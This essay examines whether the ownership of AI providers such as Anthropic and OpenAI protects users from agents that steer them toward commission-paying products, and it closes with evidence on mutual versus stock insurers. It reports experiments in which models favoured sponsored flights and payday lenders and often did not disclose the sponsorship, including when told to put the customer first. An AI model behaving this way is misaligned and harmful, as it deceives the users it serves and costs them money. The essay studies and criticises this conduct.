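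The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however much new stock Anthropic issues, so it decides ordinary shareholder votes, including the election of every director the trust does not pick. If no majority of the co-founders agrees on how to use the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. According to the Reuters story *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any takeover of the board.

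The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the sale. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Anthropic (2026), announcing Bernanke's appointment, says the trustees are independent of its managers and investors and own no equity in the company. They might have other conflicts of interest, but they would not profit from the commission on policy B.

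### The seventh director

Published accounts of the trust's power over the board differ by one seat. According to the October filing, the trust elects a majority of the directors. The Associated Press reports that the trust elects only three, that other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three more, and that the trust nominates the seventh, whose appointment or removal requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. It expects the founders to control that committee.

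Zinner's account of the final prospectus reconciles the two. The trust's share elects four of the seven directors, a majority, but one of those four seats needs an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats alone, the same number as the founders' share. Neither side can install a majority of loyal directors without the other's agreement on the seventh.

Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Reuters reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The trust's formal majority thus helped a founder join a committee where she can help block the trust's choice for the deciding seat.

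The consent rule favours whoever already holds that seat, because neither side can remove the director without the other's agreement. If the seat falls empty and the two sides cannot agree on a replacement, the board could split three against three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), the chief executive usually broke ties under the charter in force before the sale. If Anthropic kept that rule, a vacancy would favour the founders.

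### Who can override the trust

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would mean it can resist the founders only while enough employees support it. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would get shares to break ties on some corporate issues.

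Before the sale, shareholders could override the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this power as a safeguard that required a supermajority, with a threshold that would rise as the company's technology grew more powerful. In June 2026, a Harvard Law School paper reported by Fortune (2026) still treated this power as the main difference from OpenAI, although it judged Anthropic's model the better one. The post by loops found no such power in the charter and inferred that it must be in the agreement that set up the trust, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published.

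Moving power from investors to founders and employees probably helps a mission that costs money, but it's less clear that it helps users. Lichtenberg puts each co-founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so each founder holds roughly 1.4% and the seven together about 10%. One founder's stake was worth around $21 billion at the first week's closing price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

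Of Hansmann's two marks of ownership, control and earnings, the trust has some control but no earnings, Amazon and Google have earnings but no control, and the founders have both. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, d is close to zero for the trustees, because a dollar of commission income is worth almost nothing to them. For a founder who keeps the pledge, d is at least 0.2, and higher if the founder values the causes that receive the rest. For managers who hold shares and have made no pledge, d is one.

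The managers matter most for policy B because they would negotiate the commission and approve the system prompt. The board supervises them, and the trustees choose most of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop the steering, the trustees would first have to hear about it and then persuade or replace directors. Gadinis doubts that they could always replace enough directors, since they "may not be able to remove a majority".

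Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the trust arrangement was "a gamble of sorts" on the character of a few people. He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence.

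Anthropic says it designed the trust to keep trustees away from the company's financial results so that they could judge the balance independently. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an attempt to adapt ordinary corporate governance to the challenges of very powerful AI, and the 2023 account for the Harvard forum calls it a "modest experiment". The company declined to comment on the Reuters story. Its defence partly answers the complaint about investors, since holders of Class A and Class N shares cannot outvote the founders, but it doesn't answer the complaint that founders can block the seventh director.

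### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors through a special class of shares called Class N. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry almost no votes.

On paper, the Foundation has more control over OpenAI's board than the trust has over Anthropic's, because no committee of founders has to approve its choices. It also has a financial interest, which the trust lacks. If ChatGPT steered the woman to policy B, the Foundation's 26% stake would entitle it to about €4.75 of the additional €18.25, before costs and tax. The Foundation would spend the money on charitable work, but it would still gain from the steering.

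The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to attach conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. California's memorandum with OpenAI confirms the Foundation's right to choose the directors. It also lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. The company must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

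That rule on safety goes further than the Delaware statute, which always requires directors to weigh shareholders' interests. The conditions also have a better enforcer, because an attorney general can demand documents and does not profit from OpenAI's sales, while a shareholder with $2 million of stock has less access and a financial interest in those sales. However, none of the conditions Stokel-Walker describes covers commissions or advertising, and it would be hard to argue that a slanted insurance recommendation is a safety issue.

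Most of the criticism concerns the overlap between the two boards. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she thinks that it is hard for people on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and that outsiders can hardly judge the company's governance because it has to publish so little.

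OpenAI has made some changes to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and observes meetings of the company's board without a vote. Still, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone standing in for him normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee has to step in to change that decision, and its right to do so does little if it goes unused. The agreement could also change. One expert in the Fortune report said it would not be surprising for OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to modify it if the structure hurt a sale of shares.

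### A duty to humanity is not a duty to the user

The woman might still end up with policy B even if the trustees are wise, the founders cooperate, and the directors take the public benefit seriously when it is expensive.

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, may not sacrifice a client's interests to help someone else unless the client agrees. Lange argues that AI companies owe their users a duty of this kind. The directors of a PBC have almost the opposite job, because they must balance different groups' interests and decide when one group's should give way to another's. If they honestly conclude that a large gain in safety research justifies a small loss to insurance customers, they have met their legal duty, whereas a lawyer could be struck off for applying the same reasoning to a client's money.

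About 13% of Anthropic's profit would eventually go to good causes, because the Public Benefit Fund owns about 5% of the company and the founders have promised to give away four-fifths of their 10%. That is about €2.40 of the extra €18.25 from policy B. Even without being greedy, a trustee who worries mainly about catastrophic risk might see insurance commissions as a fairly harmless way to pay for preventing it, especially compared with selling a dangerous model. The trustees' expertise also suggests these priorities, since the filing lists AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise but not consumer protection.

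The agent in Riedl and Desai's phonograph example put a public benefit ahead of its user in much the same way. It chose a more expensive vendor that opposed animal cruelty, though the user had not asked it to, and the user paid the difference.

In other cases the public should come first. A user may ask an agent to help break into a hospital's computers, and a loyal agent would do it. The woman might want the agent to leave her asthma off the insurer's form so that she pays less. That would be bad for her if she fell ill and the insurer found out, but even if it never did, honest customers would pay for it through their premiums. A charter that imposes a duty only to users would therefore be a poor one for a company whose models can do serious damage.

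PBC status and mission-minded trustees suit those cases better than they suit steering. When someone asks for dangerous help, the user and the investors may be on the same side, since the user wants the answer and the company wants the customer. It is the public that needs protection. Kreps asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will loosen their models' restrictions as competition grows, particularly from Chinese models that refuse less. Policy B, by contrast, benefits the investors at the user's expense. The rest of the public barely notices, and a board watching for harm to humanity might not notice either.

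Anthropic's stated purpose is so broad that its directors would be free either to ban commissions or to allow them. They could ban them on the grounds that users are part of humanity and that a company which quietly cheats them is not developing AI responsibly, which is a fair reading of the purpose. Steering on a large scale would also harm people other than the users, because insurers that sell good policies would lose business to insurers that pay more for placement. But the woman would have no way of knowing whether the company's directors took this view.

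A provider could write a narrower purpose into its charter. Delaware defines a public benefit as a positive effect on one or more categories of people, other than shareholders as such, so the charter could name the people who use the provider's agents and commit the provider to recommending what suits them best. The charter could also require an independent auditor to compare the agents' recommendations with the commissions on offer and publish the results every year. Trustees who had to read that audit would be much more likely to notice policy B than trustees watching for catastrophes.

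Even then, users could not enforce the charter. They would be better protected if the provider repeated the promise in its contract with them, because they could then sue if the provider broke it. An ordinary investor-owned company could sign the same contract.

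## The view that income, competition and law matter more than ownership

Some people doubt that a provider's ownership matters much to someone buying insurance through its agent. An ordinary company can sign the same promise as a nonprofit, so they look instead at how the provider earns its money, how easily its users can leave, what its managers gain personally and what a court can make it do. On this view, a cooperative funded by commissions will steer the buyer toward policies that pay it more, while a listed company funded by subscriptions mostly won't.

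### Two companies with the same legal form

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but only OpenAI sells advertising. ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026, even though a nonprofit can appoint and remove OpenAI's whole board.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Harvard audience in May 2024 that he hated ads and saw them as a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). In January 2026 the company announced that it would introduce ads, and Fortune (2026) pointed to the enormous cost of running advanced models. It began testing them with American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day.

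The sceptics can make a cleaner comparison between those plans than between two companies. A free user and a subscriber on a more expensive plan deal with the same provider, with the same owners, charter and directors, but advertisers pay to reach only the free user.

By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then, so its ads were earning less than a dollar a year per weekly user. A single sale of policy B would earn a provider €25, more than ChatGPT's ads earn in a year from two dozen average users. If assistants start buying things for people, commissions will tempt providers far more than ads do now.

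### How an ad reaches the woman's screen

Suppose a user asks the free version of ChatGPT about insurance for Canada. OpenAI's software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find ads that might fit. A language model trained for this job reads the conversation and nominates candidates. Other checks remove ads that break the rules, have run out of budget or seem irrelevant, and an auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. The ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes these steps and reports that the ads and the answers run on separate models and code.

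OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, that it labels every ad, and that advertisers never see users' conversations. Conversations still affect which ads appear. If OpenAI keeps these promises, an insurer cannot pay to have its policy included in an answer, which removes the simplest way to steer users.

Advertising could still affect answers less directly. Most advertisers in ChatGPT now pay by the click or bid for results such as sales. An answer that settles the woman's choice by recommending policy A gives her little reason to click on an ad, while one that leaves her undecided may earn OpenAI money. If the company ever trained its answering model on a measure that rose with clicks, her answers would get worse even with the ad system kept separate. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but outsiders would find it hard to rule out.

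Outside research has so far concentrated on who sees the ads, as in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The three researchers and Ro Encarnación had set up 91 simulated accounts. Accounts representing people on lower incomes were more likely to see ads, and most of the ads were for consumer goods, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Deda's employer, the marketing software company SE Ranking, put 50,006 shopping-related questions to ChatGPT and saw ads on about a quarter of them. We can't tell from either finding whether the answers above the ads were any different.

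In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with a few American advertisers. A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation, still inside ChatGPT, with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that this conversation is separate from ChatGPT's own answers. The woman could describe her asthma to an assistant that works for her, click on an ad, and carry on describing it to one that works for the insurer. She would see the label, but in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a label and a warning did little to change what people chose.

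OpenAI has not changed the wording of its central promise about answers since February, but it has changed the rules around it. At first, ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health. By August the company was accepting some health and finance ads, and its ad rules had changed four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI has also signed up two firms that sell ad space across the web to fill space it had not sold itself. None of this breaks a promise, since OpenAI had reserved the right to add ad formats and ways of buying ads. That reservation bothers John Battelle, a writer who has followed search advertising since Google's early days. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, expects the harmless-looking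 first version to grow as Google's and Facebook's did.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing contains no advertising business. The company still rules out ads in Claude, though Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the stock market listing and spending commitments could test that policy. Rijo counts at least $269 billion that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing. That is about eight years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026, though it would take less time because the company is growing fast. The consultancy Forrester thinks the ad-free policy is probably temporary. Its *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* argues that Altman changed his mind about ads, and that users have little reason to think Anthropic won't.

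The comparison supports the sceptics in one respect, since it shows that PBC status, even under a nonprofit parent, does not stop a company from selling ads. Anthropic may have avoided them mainly because most of its revenue comes from businesses, which pay for what they use. But neither company is owned by its users, and both have investors, so the comparison cannot show what a cooperative or an ordinary nonprofit would do. Ownership may also influence which sources of income a company chooses. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, refuses advertising, as few investor-owned magazines do, though it earns commissions when readers buy through links on its website.

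### What models do with a line about sponsors

An owner who wants commission can most easily influence the agent through its system prompt. In the flight-booking test by Wu and colleagues, a mild suggestion was enough to make most models favour airlines that paid commission. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and reasoning setting, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias towards one airline could not explain the result. Two rewordings of the suggestion made no measurable difference.

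Some customers in the test asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 mentioned a sponsored alternative to 88% of them, and Grok 4.1 Fast to all of them. The models did not invent prices or flight times, but in an average of 65% of the cases where they mentioned a sponsored flight, they did not say it was sponsored.

A harsher test involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A customer in financial trouble asked for advice, and the prompt encouraged the model to promote well-known payday lenders where this would benefit the customer. Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, including GPT-5.1 at 71%. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so at most 1% of the time. Since OpenAI and Anthropic share a legal form, the gap probably comes from how they trained their models.

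*Just Ask for a Table*, a May 2026 paper from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, repeated these experiments with ten newer models that anyone can download and two older ones from OpenAI. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. In a further test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the airline's commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most seven percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the recommendation rate by about 80 points.

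The model hardly reacted to how much the company stood to earn. It followed the prompt's instruction about sponsors but held back when the customer could not afford the ticket. A cooperative that put the same instruction in its prompt would have got the same behavior.

The researchers then tried adding one sentence to the customer's request. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

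| Added to the request | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

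When the provider's system prompt told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, the model recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. The rate fell to zero when the customer asked for a table. In the original study, GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, even when instructed to put the customer first. A user-owned provider that kept its airline deals and gave GPT-5.1 that instruction might have made things worse. Keeping the sponsors out of the prompt would have worked better.

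These results have limits. The model could see both flights, so the table was complete, and flights are easier to compare than insurance policies. The sentence that worked best asked for the cheapest acceptable option, which is poor advice for someone with asthma, because a cheap policy might exclude the condition. The researchers never tested the added sentences on the payday loans, which the two OpenAI models promoted in all 200 trials and the other models promoted in 958 of 1,000. They doubt that such advice would help people in financial distress, who cannot shop around.

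Supporters of nonprofit or user ownership can reply that owners would act earlier, by influencing whether a provider writes the line about sponsors.

### Whether users would leave

Competition might discourage providers from having their agents steer users toward expensive options. If one agent recommends expensive flights, its users can switch to another or check the recommendation elsewhere. *Just Ask for a Table* expects comparison services to do for AI assistants what Skyscanner and Kayak did for airfares. A provider could then overcharge only by about the cost of a comparison query, which is a fraction of a cent.

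Travel insurance already has comparison services, but they have not worked that way. They compete for customers' attention and then charge insurers for it, at higher rates than other sellers charged in the EU supervisor's survey.

Users also have to notice a problem before they can leave over it. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust, and that few people dismissed the ads. That may be because the ads are harmless, or because people can't tell whether the answers have changed. Anthropic can win customers by having no ads, because anyone can see whether an ad is there, but no company can easily compete on the honesty of its shortlist of insurers, since users can't tell an honest one from a slanted one.

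A promise about ChatGPT also does not bind companies that pay to use OpenAI's models in their own agents. *Ads that Talk Back* noted in 2024 that neither OpenAI nor Google prohibited others from using their models for personalised advertising.

### Managers whom nobody supervises

Even if ownership by users or by nobody removes investors' interest in commissions, managers still have interests of their own. Suppose a user-owned provider has ten million members and steering costs each of them €5 a year, or €50 million in total. A member who spent an evening studying the board candidates would be protecting only €5, with almost no chance of casting the deciding vote. Few members vote in large mutuals, and the existing board usually proposes the candidates. Nobody can buy up the votes either, whereas a bidder who thinks a listed company's managers are doing badly can buy its shares and replace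 them.

A nonprofit has no owners to vote, and people who plan to abuse the nonprofit label can make money from it. Economists call the organisations they run for-profits in disguise. American credit counselling had many of these in the early 2000s. The agencies advised people who could not pay their debts, and most were nonprofits. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sued one of the largest, AmeriDebt. It alleged that AmeriDebt told people there were no upfront fees, kept their first payment, and passed money to for-profit companies connected with insiders. In 2006 the tax authorities announced that they had audited 41 agencies, which together took more than 40% of the industry's revenue, and that all 41 had lost their tax exemption or were about to.

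Like an AI agent's users, those customers got advice they could not judge, and the nonprofit label probably made them less careful. A founder who wanted the commission on policy B could copy the method by setting up a nonprofit agent and having it pay high fees to a marketing company the founder owned.

Supporters of nonprofits and mutuals have a good reply, at least to the complaint about lazy managers. A manager who faces no takeover threat and few voters may waste money or resist change, but has less reason to earn another €18.25 by selling the wrong policy. Managers of a listed company are under pressure to take that commission, because a bidder who would take it might otherwise buy the company. The takeover pressure that sceptics say mutuals lack could therefore encourage steering.

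The reply fails when managers can privately profit, as they did in credit counselling. But such arrangements are easier to detect than steering. American nonprofits generally have to publish an annual return that lists their top staff's pay and their dealings with insiders, whereas no document shows how often an agent chose policy B for the wrong reason. The non-distribution constraint helps users most when somebody enforces it, which took the authorities years in credit counselling.

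### A duty of loyalty for every provider

If managers can get around any ownership structure, the law could instead impose the same duty on all providers. Doctors and lawyers owe loyalty to their patients and clients whether they work for a charity, a partnership or a company. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that digital companies should owe their users a similar duty.

Two recent papers apply this to AI assistants. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Jacob Erickson of Vassar College argues that when an agent is designed to seem like a trusted adviser, the companies behind it should have an adviser's duties. A provider would have to disclose a conflict of interest, remove it, or have the agent decline to answer. For instance, a platform with funding from payday lenders would have to disclose that funding when someone asked about business loans. Erickson would require disclosure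 whenever a reasonable person would think the agent was compromised.

Lange argues that a company undertakes this duty when it builds an assistant that appears attentive and invites people to depend on it, and that its terms of service cannot cancel the duty. The case for the duty is stronger the more the assistant is meant for giving advice, the more users tell it about themselves, and the longer they use it. The duty would cover a general assistant that has stored the woman's medical history for months, but it might not cover a chatbot she used once on a travel website, though that chatbot could sell her policy B just as easily.

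Lange takes three remedies for an existing conflict from the law of trusts: eliminating it, neutralising it or stopping the activity. A provider could eliminate the conflict over the woman's insurance by refusing commissions. It could neutralise it by charging €10 for every policy, whichever insurer she chose, or it could stop recommending insurance.

Existing law addresses some of these conflicts. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on who paid. In 2020 the FTC brought such a case against LendEDU, a loan comparison website. European Union law requires anyone who sells insurance to act in the customer's best interests, whoever owns the seller, but it allows commissions. That law took effect in 2018, and the supervisor's survey covers business from the year before, so the high commissions in the survey cannot show whether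 the law works.

Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in a 2019 reply to Balkin that a duty to users would clash with the loyalty that directors of companies such as Facebook already owe to shareholders, who profit from the practices the new duty would forbid. Directors may not break the law to raise profits, so the duty to users would prevail if the two conflicted directly. But shareholders would still want the profits, which would give directors a strong incentive to interpret the duty narrowly.

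Enforcement is the harder problem. In the earlier example based on Glaeser and Shleifer's model, complete disloyalty cost either founder the equivalent of $40 per user per year in conscience and reputation. Adding an expected fine of another $40 would make the for-profit provider's agent as loyal as the nonprofit's, without a change of owner. But if regulators caught one disloyal provider in ten, the fine would have to be $400 per user per year, several times what a user pays for the agent.

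The woman is unlikely to catch a provider slanting its advice, because the provider can defend almost any single recommendation, for example by saying that policy B had a better cancellation clause. Regulators could do much better with test customers, which cost little when the adviser is software. If an honest agent would recommend policy B to 30% of customers and a slanted one to 40%, a test with 1,000 customers would produce about 300 recommendations from the honest agent and 400 from the slanted one. Chance rarely moves such a count by more than about 30. With 91 customers, the number of accounts in the ChatGPT audit, the counts would be about 27 and 36, a difference that chance could almost explain.

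The regulator would also need to know what an honest agent would do. To find out, it could order the provider to rerun the same requests with the commissions removed from the prompt, which nobody could do with a human broker. This test would miss any bias from training, and the regulator would need the power to demand it and the staff to run it.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and supporters of each view could lose on some of them.

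If ownership affects quality, as supporters of nonprofits and mutuals argue, the differences should be largest where customers are least able to judge it, as with an insurer's treatment of claims or a hospital's choice of treatment. If the sceptics are right, the differences should disappear among organisations with the same income and the same kind of customers. Defenders of the PBC model need a result in between, because the model leaves profits with investors and relies on the board to refuse some of them. Simple comparisons can mislead because customers choose their providers. If careful drivers prefer mutual insurers, mutuals will look good for reasons unrelated to ownership. An organisation that changes its form while keeping its customers gives better evidence.

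A structure that protects users for five years and then fails does little for someone who has shared her medical history. Sceptics see a warning about every structure in OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit lab with donors and now has investors and an advertising business. Supporters of nonprofits would answer that the attorneys general could still demand conditions when OpenAI restructured, which no one could have done with an ordinary company. Defenders of charters rely on special shares and trusts, which have a much shorter record.

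The strongest argument for the PBC model is that it can raise money from investors who accept very little control, as Anthropic did. But a cooperative would need far less money if it rented a model instead of training its own. Sceptics still have reason to worry about a provider with low costs. If it ran short of money, commissions would be the easiest income to find, and its members might prefer them to a higher subscription.

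It is also unclear how much the evidence from insurers, banks and hospitals applies to software. A hospital that wants to provide more profitable treatments has to persuade or replace its doctors, some of whom will object. An AI provider can change one line in a system prompt and affect every user the same day. If owners mainly influence organisations through the people they employ, their influence on an AI agent could be weaker than the older evidence suggests. It could also be stronger, because the agent deals with users directly, without a professional in between who might object.

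## Evidence from mutual and investor-owned insurers

Insurance customers pay up front and learn whether the insurer pays promptly and in full only when they make a claim. By then they cannot take the loss to a better company, and a customer offered 80% of what she is owed may not realise she is due more. An insurer can therefore save money at its customers' expense without losing many of them, much as an AI agent's provider can. If customer ownership weakens that incentive, customer-owned (mutual) insurers should treat claims better than investor-owned (stock) insurers. In the United States, the two kinds have competed for well over a century, selling similar policies under the same regulators.

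### Why policyholders came to own insurers

*The Organization of Insurance Companies* (Hansmann, 1985) explains how mutual insurers arose. Someone who buys life insurance at 30 may pay the same premium every year for decades. In the early years the premium is more than the risk costs, and the insurer has to save the difference for later, when more of its customers die. An American life insurer in the 1830s could have paid those savings to its shareholders or gambled with them, and a customer who noticed could not leave without losing what she had already paid in. Mutual life insurers, which spread in the 1840s, had no shareholders to pay. Later in the century the states began to regulate insurers' reserves, and investor-owned insurers' promises became easier to believe.

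On this account, customer ownership solved a problem of trust until the law provided another solution, which supports the sceptics. Many mutuals survived after the problem was solved, though some have since become stock companies to raise capital.

*Organizational Form and Insurance Company Performance* (Born, Gentry and colleagues, 1998) traces mutual property insurers to the early 19th century, when stock insurers were reluctant to negotiate rates with individual customers and groups such as textile mill owners set up companies to insure one another. These mutuals turned away bad risks and inspected their members' buildings. Farmers in small mutuals also had reason not to make trivial claims, because a claim would raise their neighbours' premiums and the neighbours could see who had made it. People who feel that an insurer is theirs may also complain about it less, which complicates the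 evidence below.

### The gap in complaints

*Financial Intermediaries and Consumer Complaints* (Cheng, Qian and Reeb, 2016) covers the 136,232 complaints that customers made to state regulators about property and casualty insurers from 2005 to 2011. Customers turn to the regulator after failing to settle with the insurer. They submit their documents, the insurer has a few weeks to reply, and an independent arbitrator decides whether the complaint is valid. Nearly 60% of complaints ended in the customer's favour, counting compromise settlements. The most common complaint was delayed claims (31%), followed by low settlement offers (20%).

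The average stock insurer drew 46% more complaints a year than the average mutual, but it was also much larger. Pairing stock insurers with mutuals that had similar assets and profitability and the same status (independent or part of a group), then adjusting for remaining differences, reduced the gap to 21%. The journal version, *The Ownership Complaint Gap* (2019), reports the same figure. Also pairing insurers by the number of states they worked in gave a gap of 25%, and using all 1,746 insurers without pairing gave 17%.

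The gap in complaints arises almost entirely after the sale. Stock insurers drew 15% more complaints than mutuals about claims handling and 12% more about general service, but the two forms did not differ measurably in complaints about sales, prices or cancelled policies. Contract failure theory predicts roughly this, since customers can compare prices before they buy but not how insurers would handle a claim. If stock insurers merely had customers who complain more, those customers would presumably complain more about prices too.

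The 21% is an average over very uneven data. The typical insurer in the paired sample received only about two complaints a year, and in a few states, including Colorado and Virginia, mutuals received more complaints than stock insurers. The researchers also matched insurers by assets, not by number of customers. A mutual that kept larger reserves per customer would have fewer customers for the same assets, and so fewer complaints, even if it treated people no better.

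### Different customers or different treatment

People choose their insurers, so stock insurers might simply attract customers who complain more readily. The researchers reasoned that such customers would bring weaker complaints and lose more often. In the paired sample, customers won 61% of complaints against stock insurers and 63% of those against mutuals, a difference that chance could explain.

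That result rules out a large number of baseless complaints as the explanation, but stock insurers' customers may still be more willing to make justified ones. Suppose a stock insurer and a mutual each treat 100 customers badly, and another 60 customers of each wrongly believe they were treated badly. If 30% of the stock insurer's unhappy customers complain to the regulator, it gets 48 complaints, of which 30 are justified. If 25% of the mutual's do, it gets 40, of which 25 are justified. The stock insurer gets 20% more complaints, and they succeed at the same rate, although the two companies behaved identically.

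The researchers therefore followed the same insurers over time. They chose six states that each suffered a single disaster causing more than $500 million of damage, and identified insurers that did over 5% of their business there. They then counted complaints about those insurers in states the disaster had not hit. The customers in those states were much the same before and after, so a jump in complaints would suggest the insurer had changed its conduct.

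In the disaster states, complaints about both kinds of insurer rose equally. In the untouched states, complaints about stock insurers rose 2.5% more than complaints about mutuals, a small difference that could be due to chance. The gap was much larger in untouched states that supplied at least a quarter of an insurer's premiums. There, complaints about stock insurers rose by 28% in the following year, and complaints about mutuals barely moved. After a disaster in Oklahoma in 2008, for example, complaints about one stock insurer in Illinois rose by almost 30%, while complaints about a mutual with customers in both states did not rise.

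This is the study's best evidence that the gap involves how insurers treat customers, because a permanent difference between customers cannot produce a sudden jump. The cause is less certain. Cheng and colleagues suspect that stock insurers normally employ fewer claims staff and send them to the disaster, so customers elsewhere have to wait. But the stock insurers in the paired sample worked in 19 states on average, compared with about nine for the mutuals, so the stock insurers may simply have had more staff close enough to send.

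The journal version adds a test around bursts of media scrutiny, again comparing each insurer with itself. Publicity, unlike a storm, gives an insurer a reason to behave better and its customers a reason to complain. A change in complaints could come from either, so this test is harder to interpret than the disaster test. *The Ownership Complaint Gap* concludes that its results do not fit the idea that mutuals leave their customers dissatisfied.

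### Competition, regulators and insurers in trouble

Competition and law did little to reduce conflicts of interest in this study, although sceptics about ownership expect them to. The gap was almost 9% wider in the tenth of states with the least concentrated markets, where the researchers had expected it to be narrower. Claims are rare and customers learn slowly, so an insurer with many rivals may face more pressure to cut costs than to protect its reputation.

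The gap was wider in states whose insurance departments had more staff or money, and 36% wider among insurers based in New York, which has a reputation for strict rules. This may be because people complain more when they expect the regulator to act. The success rates showed no sign of this, but that check has the weakness already described.

Strict price controls widened the gap as well. It grew by 5.7% for every additional ten percentage points of an insurer's premiums that were subject to them, mainly because of complaints about denied, delayed or underpaid claims. An insurer that cannot raise its prices can still spend less on claims, and stock insurers seem to have done more of that. Capping what AI providers charge users might similarly push them towards commissions.

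The largest increase came near insolvency. Regulators step in when an insurer's capital falls below twice a risk-based minimum. As insurers approached that threshold, complaints about stock insurers rose 129% more than complaints about mutuals. Born and colleagues say shareholders might behave badly at this point because they keep the gains if a desperate bet succeeds, while policyholders bear much of the loss if it fails.

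However, these extra complaints were mostly about sales, prices and cancelled policies, and they succeeded less often. By the earlier test, the falling success rate suggests that customers were bringing weaker complaints. The researchers suggest instead that regulators went easier on companies that might collapse. They may be right, but then the success rate depends partly on regulators' worries about collapse, which makes it a less reliable measure of insurers' conduct elsewhere in the study.

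They also found that in states where the gap between the two forms grew by a typical amount, personal bankruptcies rose by about 7% the next year. More than 820,000 Americans filed for bankruptcy in 2007, so 7% would be about 57,000 people, while complaints in the whole study averaged under 20,000 a year. Most mistreated customers probably never complain, but it seems likelier that something else, such as the financial crisis, explains much of the link.

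### Lawsuits, retreats and costs

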